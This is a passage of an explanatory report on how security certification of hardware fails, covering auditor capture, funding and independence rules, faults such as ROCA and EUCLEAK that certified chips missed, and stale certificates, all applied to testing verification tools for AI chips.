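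Reputation should also help. A maker pays for a certificate because buyers trust it, and buyers will eventually stop trusting a laboratory that passes bad products. But this works only if people discover failures and can trace them to the laboratory, and a verification tool can fail without anyone noticing.

The last safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson knew of no laboratory that had lost one when they wrote *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012). That could mean the threat is weak, or that schemes correct laboratories in gentler ways and never need to go so far. They also report that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards had lost them business, which is harder for a scheme to explain. They suggest that makers should perhaps not have an unrestricted choice of laboratory when other people must rely on the result.

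### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence about who should choose and pay evaluators comes from environmental auditing in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution board. The system had safeguards much like those of a certification scheme. Audit teams needed a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

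Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half stayed in the existing system, where they chose and paid their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
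- An independent technical agency made unannounced "back-checks", repeating the measurements from a random 20% of audit visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the back-checks earned more.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants improved. The companion report, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), shows that average levels of organic waste in water were half as high among plants in the new system as among the others.

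Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not from differences in honesty between auditors.

The new system also raised the fee for an audit, from about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) to 45,000 in the first year. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the old system were probably not taking all the measurements. Several of the most reputable had cut back their auditing because they could not do accurate work at a profit. Murdoch and colleagues heard a very similar complaint from strict security laboratories. A certification scheme that changed who chooses the laboratory but kept fees too low for a proper search could not be expected to produce the same improvement.

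The researchers changed everything at once, so they can't say how much each part contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped. They also tested a simpler remedy, in which the board's own inspectors visited some plants about twice as often. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that the extra visits led to more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. They think this is because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

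### From factories to security laboratories

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But security testing has the same conflict of interest, and Gujarat is good evidence that licences and the threat of losing them may not be enough. The back-check is the hardest part to copy, because a second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney a week later, while two honest security teams can find different faults in the same product. If the second team finds a fault that the first did not report, the first may have hidden it, searched too little or been unlucky.

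Planted faults would avoid much of this problem. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist Rahman for testing people whose job is to report. For example, a shop owner could slip an extra $20 into the till and see whether the cashier mentions it. In Gujarat, this would have meant asking factories to pollute more. The method is practical in security testing because a certification body could send a laboratory a version of the product with a known fault. The maker would have to build that version and keep it secret, so the scheme would need a penalty for tipping off the laboratory.

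Random assignment would also be harder in AI verification, which has a few tools and perhaps only a few laboratories that could test them well. The board had hundreds of plants, and more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. A random choice among three laboratories is still better than letting the maker choose, but each laboratory will deal with Nvidia again and may hope for consulting work from it. The draw would also have to exclude laboratories without the right skills, or the problem in the tachograph case could recur.

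Checking is more affordable when there are few products to check. The Gujarat back-checks cost about $180 per plant per year and covered one visit in five because there were so many plants. A second attack on a verification tool would cost far more, but one tool may cover 100,000 GPUs, so a scheme could reasonably pay for a second team to attack every tool.

### When a laboratory loses money by reporting a fault

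An example with invented figures shows what each reform does. Suppose a laboratory makes $60,000 profit on each evaluation and expects five more from the same maker, worth $300,000 in all. It then finds a serious fault. If reporting the fault would make the maker 50 percentage points more likely to take this work elsewhere, the laboratory would lose $150,000 in expected profit by reporting it.

If the laboratory leaves the fault out of its report, there is a 5% chance that an outsider will find it and the laboratory will be blamed. The laboratory would then lose $1 million in other business, so the expected cost of leaving the fault out is $50,000, which still makes the laboratory $100,000 better off than if it reported the fault.

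If the scheme has a second team re-examine 20% of products, and that team has a 50% chance of finding the fault, the total chance of exposure rises from 5% to 14.5%.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker chooses and pays | $150,000 | $50,000 | Silence |
| Maker chooses, central pool pays | $150,000 | $50,000 | Silence |
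| Maker chooses and pays, 20% back-checks | $150,000 | $145,000 | Silence, narrowly |
| Random assignment, central pool pays | $0 | $50,000 | Reporting |
| Random assignment, central pool pays, 20% back-checks | $0 | $145,000 | Reporting |

Central payment does not make the laboratory more independent while the maker still chooses the laboratory, because the laboratory still fears losing the next job. Random assignment removes that fear. Central payment then helps by stopping the maker from delaying the fee or haggling over it after a bad report.

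The current system works better for faults that are cheap to repair. A maker may be glad to hear about a bug that its engineers can fix in a week. If reporting the bug raises the chance of losing the customer by only 10 percentage points, reporting costs the laboratory $30,000, and the laboratory will still do it. With these figures, staying silent becomes more profitable at about 17 percentage points. Capture therefore does the most damage with expensive faults, such as a design flaw in a chip that the maker has already sold in large numbers. Those may well be the faults that matter most for AI verification.

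A laboratory can also avoid the problem by searching less thoroughly. Suppose a shorter search would save $100,000 but miss the fault. Random assignment doesn't discourage this, because the laboratory gets its fee either way. If a fault is certain to exist, the expected penalty for missing it is $50,000 without back-checks and $145,000 with them, so back-checks make the full search worthwhile. But the laboratory doesn't know whether a fault exists. If it puts the chance at 50%, the expected penalty with back-checks drops to about $73,000, and the short search is more profitable. Back-checks on every product would raise that figure to about $263,000.

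In these calculations, a laboratory is penalised as much for missing a fault as for hiding one. Equal penalties would be unfair to honest testers, who also miss faults, and could drive small firms out of the work. A fairer scheme would judge a laboratory on its record over several evaluations, including how many planted faults it found.

### Where the money could come from

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They report that a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies generally funds AI assessment today. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted to see progress on the question by the end of 2026. The choices for funding tests of verification hardware are much the same.

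**A fee from the maker** is the easiest funding to arrange because it needs no new law, and the money grows with the number of products. The worked example suggests that the fee is tolerable if somebody else chooses the laboratory and sets the price, but risky if the maker does both.

**An industry levy** would spread the cost, and no payment would be tied to a particular test. If a GPU costs about $25,000, a levy of $50 would add 0.2% to the price. It would raise $5 million on the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, which is more than ARIA has set aside for its red team. Duflo and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for Gujarat, in which the plants would pay into the central pool and the board would treat non-payment as an offence. Making payment compulsory is essential for AI chips, because Nvidia would probably pay most of the levy and could threaten to stop if contributions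 were voluntary.

**Insurers** have the right incentives in some markets. Anderson says the insurance industry tests burglar alarms in its own laboratories, for instance by giving one person two weeks to look for flaws. If the laboratory approves a bad alarm, the insurers pay for the burglary. Brundage and colleagues think insurers could be natural customers for AI audits. Insurers are a poor fit for AI verification tools, because nobody insures an export control agency against believing a false location report. The closest equivalent to an insurer is the agency that relies on the tool.

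**A government budget** would put that agency in charge, and governments can afford it. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But testers would then depend on officials instead of makers. NIST's reliance on the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG is one example of the problem, and Anderson describes another. GCHQ wanted the British health service to use encryption software that kept spare keys for the authorities. In trials, a £3,000 Danish product without this feature worked, while a £100,000 British product with it did not. Anderson says a company licensed by GCHQ to do evaluations then reported the opposite. He doesn't know whether somebody told the company what to write or whether it guessed. The Commerce Department would have a milder conflict of interest, because a bad result would show that a tool it had made compulsory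 was easy to fool.

**Philanthropy** can pay for tests that no maker or government has asked for. Grantmakers such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI, don't sell chips. But the field is so small that the same funder could easily fund both a tool and the red team testing it, and would hope that the tool succeeds. Grants also end, while a tool needs testing for as long as people use it.

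Independent funding doesn't guarantee that testers are independent. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors depend on AI companies for access to future models, and may soften their criticism to keep it. Drimer and colleagues avoided this dependence by buying terminals for under $20. AI servers are far too expensive for that, and only the maker can supply the design documents. In Lucid's testbed, the institute that directs the attacks also controls the machines, so it doesn't depend on the maker for access to hardware, but it still needs the maker's design documents.

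Prizes can make the certification body share the cost of a careless evaluation by a laboratory it supervises. Drimer and colleagues proposed a mandatory reward for anyone who finds a vulnerability in a certified product that the public must rely on, set at $10,000 for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. The certification body would pay it, not the maker or the laboratory. But a body that owes $100,000 for each fault will be tempted to argue that the fault is out of scope, so somebody else would have to judge the claims.

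Anderson explains that NASA went further for crewed spaceflight software: it hired a competitor of the company that built the system and tied the competitor's pay to the number of bugs it found. If AI chips were tested this way, AMD's engineers would be motivated to find faults in Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia would have good reason not to show them its designs. Paying per bug also gives nothing to a team that searches thoroughly and finds none, so it works better as a bonus on top of a fixed fee.

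When the law requires a tool, a compulsory levy on its sales looks like the best main source of funds for testing it, provided that neither the makers nor the officials who chose the tool can pick the testers. Prototypes have no sales to tax, so governments and philanthropy will have to fund their testing.

### Rules for independence

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to limit the ties between auditors and the companies they audit:

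- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.
- An audit firm should not depend on one client for a large part of its income. Other fields often draw the line at 10% or 15% of annual fees.
- Payment should never depend on the result, and firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.
- People who move between a company and its auditor, in either direction, should wait for a cooling-off period first.
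- Contracts should have standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for an auditor who accepts less access or weaker reporting.
- An independent body should set standards, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw their credentials if necessary. The model is the board that oversees American company auditors, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal.

The income limit would be hard for some AI verification laboratories to meet. A laboratory that did one $300,000 evaluation a year for Nvidia would need total fees of at least $2 million to stay under 15%, or $3 million to stay under 10%. A large testing company could easily do that, but a small team that specialises in attacking AI hardware probably could not, because it would have few customers besides Nvidia. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem among AI companies and accept that the limit may have to be higher.

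Cooling-off periods would also exclude some of the few people who know the subject. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. This would suit a GPU evaluation, where a former Nvidia engineer could save the red team months of work. The engineer should not decide what the team attacks or what goes into the report.

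Several people who helped write the paper work for organisations that already do AI assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they are partly writing rules for their own trade. The rules are still stricter than most current practice, in which developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts case by case.

Disclosure and cooling-off periods impose little burden and are worth having, but most of the rules would still allow a company to choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and licensing and rotation rules did not prevent them in Gujarat. If governments set up an oversight body for AI verification tools, they should therefore give it the power to assign laboratories as well as inspect them.

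## What was broken after certification and what the tests had left out

A laboratory that depends on a product's maker may keep quiet about a fault or stop searching early. But a better contract would not have prevented some failures of certified products, in which competent evaluators examined the faulty part and saw nothing wrong, or were never asked to examine it.

### Five faults in certified products

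The best-documented cases involve products that protect secret keys, as an AI chip must when it signs an attestation.

- Several encrypted USB drives left the password check to a program on the user's computer, which an attacker could tamper with, according to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010).
- The chip in some of Taiwan's citizen identity cards produced repetitive numbers when it should have produced random ones, so outsiders could work out some of the secret keys. The finders explain this in SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*.
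- A function for generating keys quickly, supplied by the German chip maker Infineon, gave the keys a pattern that let others calculate the secret key from the public one. The finders announced this fault, called ROCA, in CRoCS's *Public disclosure*.
- Some trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that keep a computer's keys, took slightly different times to sign messages, and the differences could reveal the secret key. The maker's notice, STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation*, matches a 2019 finding called TPM-Fail.
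- Infineon's signing software had another timing fault, EUCLEAK, which allowed someone with brief physical access and specialised equipment to extract a key. NinjaLab, a security firm, published it in 2024.

| Product and certificate | Years the fault stood | Finder | What the certificate covered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim; FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | Unknown | SySS, a German security firm | The cryptographic module, not the program on the computer | Kingston replaced drives; SanDisk and Verbatim updated the program |
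| Taiwan's citizen cards; chip at Common Criteria EAL4+, card at FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | About 5 | An international team of cryptographers | The chip, and the card in one of its two modes | The ministry cancelled the keys it knew were weak, then began replacing the rest of the batch |
| Infineon's key generation (ROCA); Common Criteria up to EAL6+, and FIPS 140-2 | At least 5 | Masaryk University and partners | The software library, including the faulty function | Infineon wrote a new version; Estonia renewed its identity cards online |
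| STMicroelectronics TPMs (TPM-Fail); Common Criteria | Unknown | An academic team | The TPM and its firmware | New firmware, which a laboratory and the French certification body evaluated |
| Infineon's signing software (EUCLEAK); Common Criteria, and FIPS 140 for some products that use it | 14 | Thomas Roche of NinjaLab | The software, including its resistance to physical attack | Infineon patched it; Germany recertified three TPM versions |

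In the two oldest cases, the product certificates remained in force after the flaws were discovered. The USB drives' certificates were still valid when Nextgov reported the fault in January 2010. The Taiwanese card's certificate later became "historical", but sec-certs' *HICOS PKI Smart Card* attributes this to a routine change in the rules on random number generators. The chip's certificate dates from 2004, and sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows it as valid until September 2019, seven years after the researchers reported the weak keys.

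### Faults that evaluators missed

The ROCA flaw was in a part that evaluators had examined. Infineon acknowledges in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the function as part of a larger software library. The company says in its defence that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness, and that the researchers had to develop new methods to exploit one. This is a fair point, because Common Criteria evaluators do not judge the mathematics of encryption algorithms, and a method of generating keys is close to the boundary of what they evaluate.

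But anyone who looked at enough keys could see the pattern. CRoCS, the Masaryk University laboratory that led the work, says its researchers analysed many keys from various smartcards statistically, without taking apart any chip or code. An evaluator could probably have noticed that the keys weren't random enough, even without knowing how to exploit them. The flaw was serious because an attacker needed only the public key and some rented computing, which CRoCS estimated would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

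Infineon's shorter notice, *Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, calls the function "seldom used, but important". The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports at least a billion affected chips worldwide, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards. These descriptions could both be accurate, since a chip can contain the function without using it. The function was important in Estonia, where people use the card to sign documents and log in to almost 5,000 services.

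EUCLEAK is harder to excuse, because resistance to physical attack is a main reason to buy this type of chip. NinjaLab counts about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels that missed the fault. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be under 2%. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the fault, or the evaluations were not independent.

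The second explanation is probably a large part of the answer. When a maker builds a product on a certified chip, its evaluators normally rely on the chip's existing certificate. Recertification can also be narrow. BSI (2024) describes the October 2024 certificate for one Infineon TPM as the fifth recertification, covering only the new software version. Code that passes once may therefore get little further scrutiny for years.

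Evaluators also had some warning before EUCLEAK became public. Besides TPM-Fail, there was Minerva, a timing fault that a Masaryk University team found five years earlier, in 2019. Řezník and Švenda's *A data-driven approach for analyzing Common Criteria and FIPS 140 security certificates* describes it as a way to extract the same type of signing key. The payment terminals that Drimer and colleagues broke are another example, since they passed evaluation even though Visa's rules required them to resist cheap attacks.

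To catch faults like these, a test programme needs people who don't start from the first evaluation's conclusions. Every few years, a new team could examine each widely used component from scratch and read the old report only after finishing its own. The programme could also collect keys and signatures from thousands of devices and look for patterns. This is cheap, needs no design documents, and would have had a good chance of exposing ROCA.

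### Parts that nobody had to test

The USB drives encrypted files with a strong, standard method. NIST's initial analysis correctly placed the fault in "the software authorizing decryption, rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST". But buyers cared whether a stranger who found a lost drive could read their confidential files, and the certificate covered only part of what prevented that. NIST said it was considering whether to change its certification process.

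The makers also disagreed about how much they needed to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* quotes Verbatim as saying that the problem did not apply to the hardware, so Verbatim issued new software, as SanDisk did. Kingston recalled three product lines. According to its press release in StorageNewsletter's *Kingston to Replace Affected Secure USB Flash Drives* (2010), the replacements had "an improved security architecture".

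The same gap exists in more recent products. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, which draws on a database of public FIPS 140-3 records, found that certified modules often depend on boot software outside the certified boundary. Some use versions of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts a device and may check its firmware first. The security company Binarly recently found new faults in that check.

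The certificate record doesn't show which products have these faults. A maker may have copied U-Boot ten years ago, changed it and applied only some of the later fixes, and the version number in the security documents won't show this. The author advises Binarly, so he has a reason to stress examining finished firmware, but he discloses the role and his point doesn't depend on Binarly's product. He sees a certificate as a starting point for questions to the maker, such as whether anyone has analysed the firmware it shipped.

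To fix this, the programme should base the scope of testing on the claim being certified. If a location tool is meant to show that a chip is in Malaysia, the programme should list everything that has to work for the tool's report to be true, including the key, the firmware, the landmark servers and the service that calculates the result. Each item should either have its own test or be listed as untested on the front of the certificate. Some certificates would look less impressive, but they would give relying parties useful information.

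### A safe mode that some cards did not use

T-Systems, a German laboratory, tested the chip in Taiwan's cards, and DOMUS, a laboratory accredited for FIPS 140, separately tested the finished card. The card's operating system had two modes, and only the "FIPS mode" checked the chip's random numbers for obvious failures and processed them further before using them.

The certifiers knew that the card had two modes. They certified it only "When operated in FIPS mode", but the other mode stayed on the card. The Taiwanese authority that issued the cards later estimated that about 10,000 had gone out in the wrong mode through "human error".

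The chip's evaluation contained a similar assumption. The certification report stated that the developer of the card's software "shall" process the random numbers further, but the chip got its certificate whether or not anyone did. Both evaluations therefore relied on somebody else to follow instructions, and neither scheme checked the cards that citizens received.

According to SmartFacts, the website of the people who found the fault, there is no evidence that any evaluator assessed the design of the random number generator, and the tests covered only a small number of chips in a limited range of conditions. The first claim rests on an absence of public evidence, so a confidential report could contradict it. The second matters because small samples are likely to miss rare faults. If one chip in 10,000 misbehaves, a laboratory that tests 20 chips has a 0.2% chance of including a bad one,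 and it would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. Studying the design to find out what might make it fail is a much better use of the laboratory's time.

The researchers found the weak keys by comparing millions of public keys and reported the first results in April 2012. The authority initially cancelled only the keys that the comparison had exposed. SmartFacts argues that the authority should have treated them as a sign that the whole generation of cards was unsafe. By September 2013, the number of weak keys found had reached 184, and the authority had begun contacting 408 registration offices to trace and replace the other vulnerable cards in the batch.

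Nobody in Taiwan wanted the wrong mode, but an AI operator that wants to cheat might choose it deliberately, so a warning on the certificate is not enough. The safest solution is for the maker to remove any mode that the evaluation didn't cover. If customers need such a mode for other work, attestation can help, because the chip can report its settings and the relying party can reject reports from an uncertified mode. The test programme should also check a random sample of installed units against the version that passed.

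Řezník and Švenda think the documents make this harder than it should be. Certificates describe the boundaries of the tested product informally, and users often can't tell whether they are running the tested configuration. They recommend a machine-readable description, with an automatic installation process that produces the right settings. Řezník knows the problem from the maker's side because he manages certifications at Red Hat, a software company that has to keep its products within these boundaries.

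### Physical attacks that the maker excludes

A product can work as promised and still fail the people who rely on it if its maker's security claims covered only weaker attackers. Trusted execution environments are the most important example for AI verification. In 2025, university researchers published physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's environments, and both companies said such attacks were outside the protection they intended to provide. Nvidia likewise did not design the confidential computing in its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, as Harack and colleagues noted.

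This is a reasonable position for a product aimed at cloud customers, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings and would have to pay more for a chip that also resisted an attacker with laboratory equipment. But an AI operator has the physical access that the makers leave out. A regulator would therefore be wrong to depend on the product alone, even though the researchers and the makers may both be right about it.

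The response to EUCLEAK shows how much a fault's seriousness depends on the assumed attacker. Yubico makes YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to accounts, and older models contain the faulty Infineon software. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the fault as moderate, with a score of 4.9 out of 10, and the company had no replacement programme. Owners can't update the old devices, because Yubico blocks firmware changes as a security measure. Yubico advised owners to keep hold of their YubiKeys and to cancel any they lost.

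That advice is sound for an employee who uses a YubiKey to open a work account, and NinjaLab agrees that using an affected device is safer than using none. But the advice works only if the owner is honest. Yubico also acknowledged that an attacker who extracted the attestation key could make a fraudulent device pass as genuine. A relying party that distrusts the device's owner would have to treat this as a critical fault.

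Features designed for cooperative users can cause the same problem. Ansari points out that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for calculations, memory use and power, which regulators could adapt at low cost. But the counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. He therefore considers them the weakest of three on-chip metering approaches when the operator is hostile, though they may be useful for domestic regulation where companies cooperate.

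More hours of testing won't solve this if the testers keep to the maker's list of attacks. Before testing starts, someone representing the relying party should compare that list with the attacks an operator could carry out. If the maker has excluded any of those attacks, the programme should either refuse to certify the chip for this use or require another protection, such as a sealed enclosure, and test the two together.

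### Sensors outside the chip

In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop, which considered what to do when attestation is not enough. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, concludes that methods that depend mainly on attestations from inside a data centre are "likely to be insufficient on their own" against a state that controls it.

The workshop's alternative was to add outside measurements of power use and other physical signs of activity. Lucid's testbed does something similar when it checks an operator's list of jobs against power and network readings. Such readings are coarse, which is partly an advantage because they are less likely to reveal commercial secrets.

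Participants also discussed enclosures that prevent or record physical interference, sensors with open designs, and re-running samples of the work. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. These layers are meant to make it harder to cheat secretly, without assuming that any one of them is perfect.

If the layers fail independently, a cheating operator is less likely to get past all of them than past any one. Suppose the operator has a 30% chance of getting past attestation and a 50% chance of getting past the outside sensors. Its chance of getting past both is then 15%. If there is also a 10% chance that a single weakness defeats both, for example in the computer that combines their reports, the operator's overall chance of success rises to 23.5%.

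EUCLEAK affected both YubiKeys and Infineon's TPMs because they used the same software, so a buyer who combined them for extra safety would have had the same weakness in both. An AI verification programme should ask makers for a list of the components and software libraries in each layer, and should avoid using the same ones in every layer.

The workshop's conclusion is expert judgement, not an experimental result, and some of the speakers develop the methods that the summary recommends. It is still persuasive because it follows from who controls the building. A red team could test it fairly directly by assuming that attestation has already failed and trying to hide a breach from the remaining layers. If the team usually succeeds, the outside sensors add little security.

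### A biased sample

Defenders of certification can object that a list of broken products is bound to make it look bad, because such a list leaves out most of what certification achieves. Unlike faults, products that resist attack don't make the news. The public also never hears about the faults that laboratories find and makers repair before certification.

Certification has had some visible successes. After NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, STMicroelectronics (2024) announced that the fault did not affect its products with certificates covering this type of attack, because their calculation always takes the same time. The company competes with Infineon, and the same bulletin warns that no level of certification can guarantee resistance to every attack. Heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that BSI investigated German identity cards, passports and residence permits, some of which contain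 Infineon chips, and concluded that the attack would not work on them. But these documents were unaffected because they don't combine the chips with Infineon's faulty software, which is evidence for using different suppliers more than for the quality of the evaluations.

Faults found after certification may also go undisclosed. Two months after EUCLEAK was announced, most makers of products that might have the fault had not said whether they did, according to the German security consultancy Secorvo (2024). BSI's public entry for the recertified TPM mentions only "optimizations and bugfixes". The connection with EUCLEAK emerged when BSI answered a journalist's questions, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Intelligence agencies and criminals who find a fault have even less reason to publish it.

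Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this record. Řezník and Švenda report 1,606 active Common Criteria certificates in June 2022, of which 568 were for smartcards and similar chips. Skilled outsiders have attacked only some of those products, and the EUCLEAK fault alone went undetected through about 80 evaluations, so dividing five faults by 1,606 could greatly understate how often certification fails.

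Counting entries in a public database of faults is also unreliable. Řezník and Švenda's team labelled thousands of certificates by hand, but its software matched products to the database with only 90% accuracy. Many of the matched faults don't apply to the certified version, because the maker has repaired them or the tested configuration avoids them. A count could therefore make certified products look worse than they are.

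The record is also biased towards faults that outsiders can find without the maker's help. Researchers found the weak keys in Taiwan by comparing public keys, and ROCA by studying keys from cards they could use themselves. Roche worked out how Infineon's software behaved because he found a programmable card with a similar chip. A fault visible only in confidential design documents is much less likely to become public, although a state might obtain those documents.

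The five cases are still good evidence of how certified products can fail, because one example is enough to show that a type of failure is possible. They don't show which type is most common, so a programme should check for every type rather than divide its budget according to how often each appears in the list.

Řezník and Švenda want certification bodies to measure periodically how much certification improves security. Švenda helped find ROCA, so he is hardly neutral, but the measurements could also help defenders of certification prove their case. A certification body could choose certified products at random, pay new teams to attack them and publish the results, including those for products that withstood the attacks. Because of the random selection, the estimated failure rate would not depend on which products interested researchers. If tests of 20 products found serious faults in two,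 the best estimate of the failure rate would be 10%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%.

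## How long a certificate stays true

A product that deserved its certificate when it passed may not deserve it two years later. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, interviewed in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), calls the documents behind a certificate "a snapshot of the product in the past". A buyer can learn from them what a laboratory evaluated, but not what researchers have found since, what the maker has changed, or whether the certificate is still active.

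### How certificates go stale

A certificate most often stops being true because the product is updated, since the certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. Changes around the product can have the same effect. Hurst (2026) explains in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a module is outside its tested configuration if it runs on an operating system that the laboratory didn't use, and that adding a newly tested system takes a separate submission. An operator could therefore take a verification tool outside its tested configuration just by upgrading its servers.

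A component can also fail while the product around it stays the same, as happened with identity cards that used Infineon's faulty key generation. Attackers improve too, and an attack that took a specialist four months during the laboratory's evaluation may take a student a weekend once someone publishes the method.

Finally, the standard itself can change. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the encryption and signature algorithms that a quantum computer could break. If a chip has one of the old signature algorithms fixed in its circuits, no software update can make it meet the new standards. The replacement may also have to happen sooner than planned, because Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some algorithms without using a quantum computer.

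### Validity periods and lists

Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. FIPS 140-3 validations also last five years, or two if they are "interim", according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. NIST then sorts modules by status:

- US federal agencies may use **active** modules in new and existing systems.
- They may use **historical** modules only in existing systems.
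- They may not use **revoked** modules at all.

A module with no faults can still be moved to the historical list because the standard it was certified under has been replaced. NIST stopped accepting new products under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the historical list on 22 September 2026, while *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives the date as 21 September. NIST advised agencies to keep using the old modules until replacements were available.

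It is reasonable to keep using existing systems when only their paperwork is out of date. That would be a poor response to a weakness in an AI verification tool, because an operator can exploit the units already installed. A certification programme for these tools should therefore have separate labels for "the standard has changed" and "we suspect a fault".

When a product changes during the five years, Common Criteria has the maker write an impact analysis. If the change counts as minor, the certification body can issue a maintenance update without a full new evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 of these updates for products in which a vulnerability had become public after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, repaired three faults that had been public before the product was first certified. Another changed the manual to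 keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several dismissed a vulnerability as out of scope and gave the reasons only in the confidential impact analysis. A recent maintenance date is therefore weak evidence that the maker has fixed anything.

The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, imposes firmer duties. Under the Commission's 2024 regulation, a maker that holds a certificate must have a procedure for handling vulnerabilities, analyse those that may affect the certified product, and report to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

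### The patching dilemma

When somebody finds a fault in a validated module, the maker can often repair it within weeks, but the certificate doesn't cover the repaired version. Users must then choose between a module with a known fault and one without a certificate. The choice is especially awkward for federal agencies, because under NIST's rule unvalidated cryptography counts as no encryption at all.

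The wait for a new certificate can be long. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released a version with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025. That version received its FIPS certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. By December, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst examined covered either of the two main new algorithms. He warns that organisations may face a deadline to switch with no validated product available.

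Much of the delay comes before anyone at NIST reads the laboratory's report. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* shows that one Intel module spent at least 341 days on the public list of modules in process, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer. The review and the laboratory's answers to comments took the remaining three months. A module for storage drives had waited at least 254 days by early June 2026 and still had no reviewer, according to sec-certs' *SK hynix PS1010 And PS1030 NVMe Opal SEDs*. These are only two cases, and NIST isn't always responsible for the delay. A review can't begin until the laboratory has paid a fee, and the next step may be up to the laboratory or the maker, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

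Řezník and Švenda report that at Red Hat, new vulnerabilities come to light while a module is in the queue for certification. The company supports an ordinary release of its software for only six months, too short a time to certify it, so it seeks Common Criteria certificates for the releases it supports for longer. The American Common Criteria scheme also requires a search for known vulnerabilities that is no more than 30 days old, and a late discovery can force the maker to change the product just before the evaluation ends.

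If a maker releases new firmware every three months and each version takes a year to certify, the newest certified version is always four releases behind the current one, even if the maker submits every version.

Owners of most security products want to install patches, but the certificate covers only the old version. An AI operator may prefer the old version if it has learned to exploit a known fault in it. It can then refuse the update and truthfully say that it is running the only certified firmware. Honest operators also have reason to hesitate, because a patch is new code in their data centre and nobody independent has checked whether it leaks their secrets.

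The relying party should decide in advance which version it will accept. For example, it could give operators 30 days to install a security fix and then stop accepting reports from the old version. The original red team would retest the parts that changed and look for new leaks, after which the fixed version would get a provisional certificate for six months. A different team would do the full evaluation during those six months. NIST set a precedent for provisional approval in June 2024 when it introduced interim validations, which it says have greatly increased the rate at which it processes submissions.

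### Faults that appear after certification

A study by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues is the best evidence on how often certified products turn out to have known faults. They downloaded the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, extracted details with 472 search patterns, and matched the products to the US National Vulnerability Database by maker, name and version.

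The study found at least one publicly known vulnerability for each of 362 certified products. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the certification date, and about 40% became public while the certificate was still valid. The figures exclude smartcards because that industry rarely reports faults to the vulnerability database.

A fault that appears later isn't necessarily one the laboratory should have caught, and public vulnerability records can be matched to certified products only roughly. The 59% therefore can't be used as a failure rate, but it is a good reason to keep checking products after certification.

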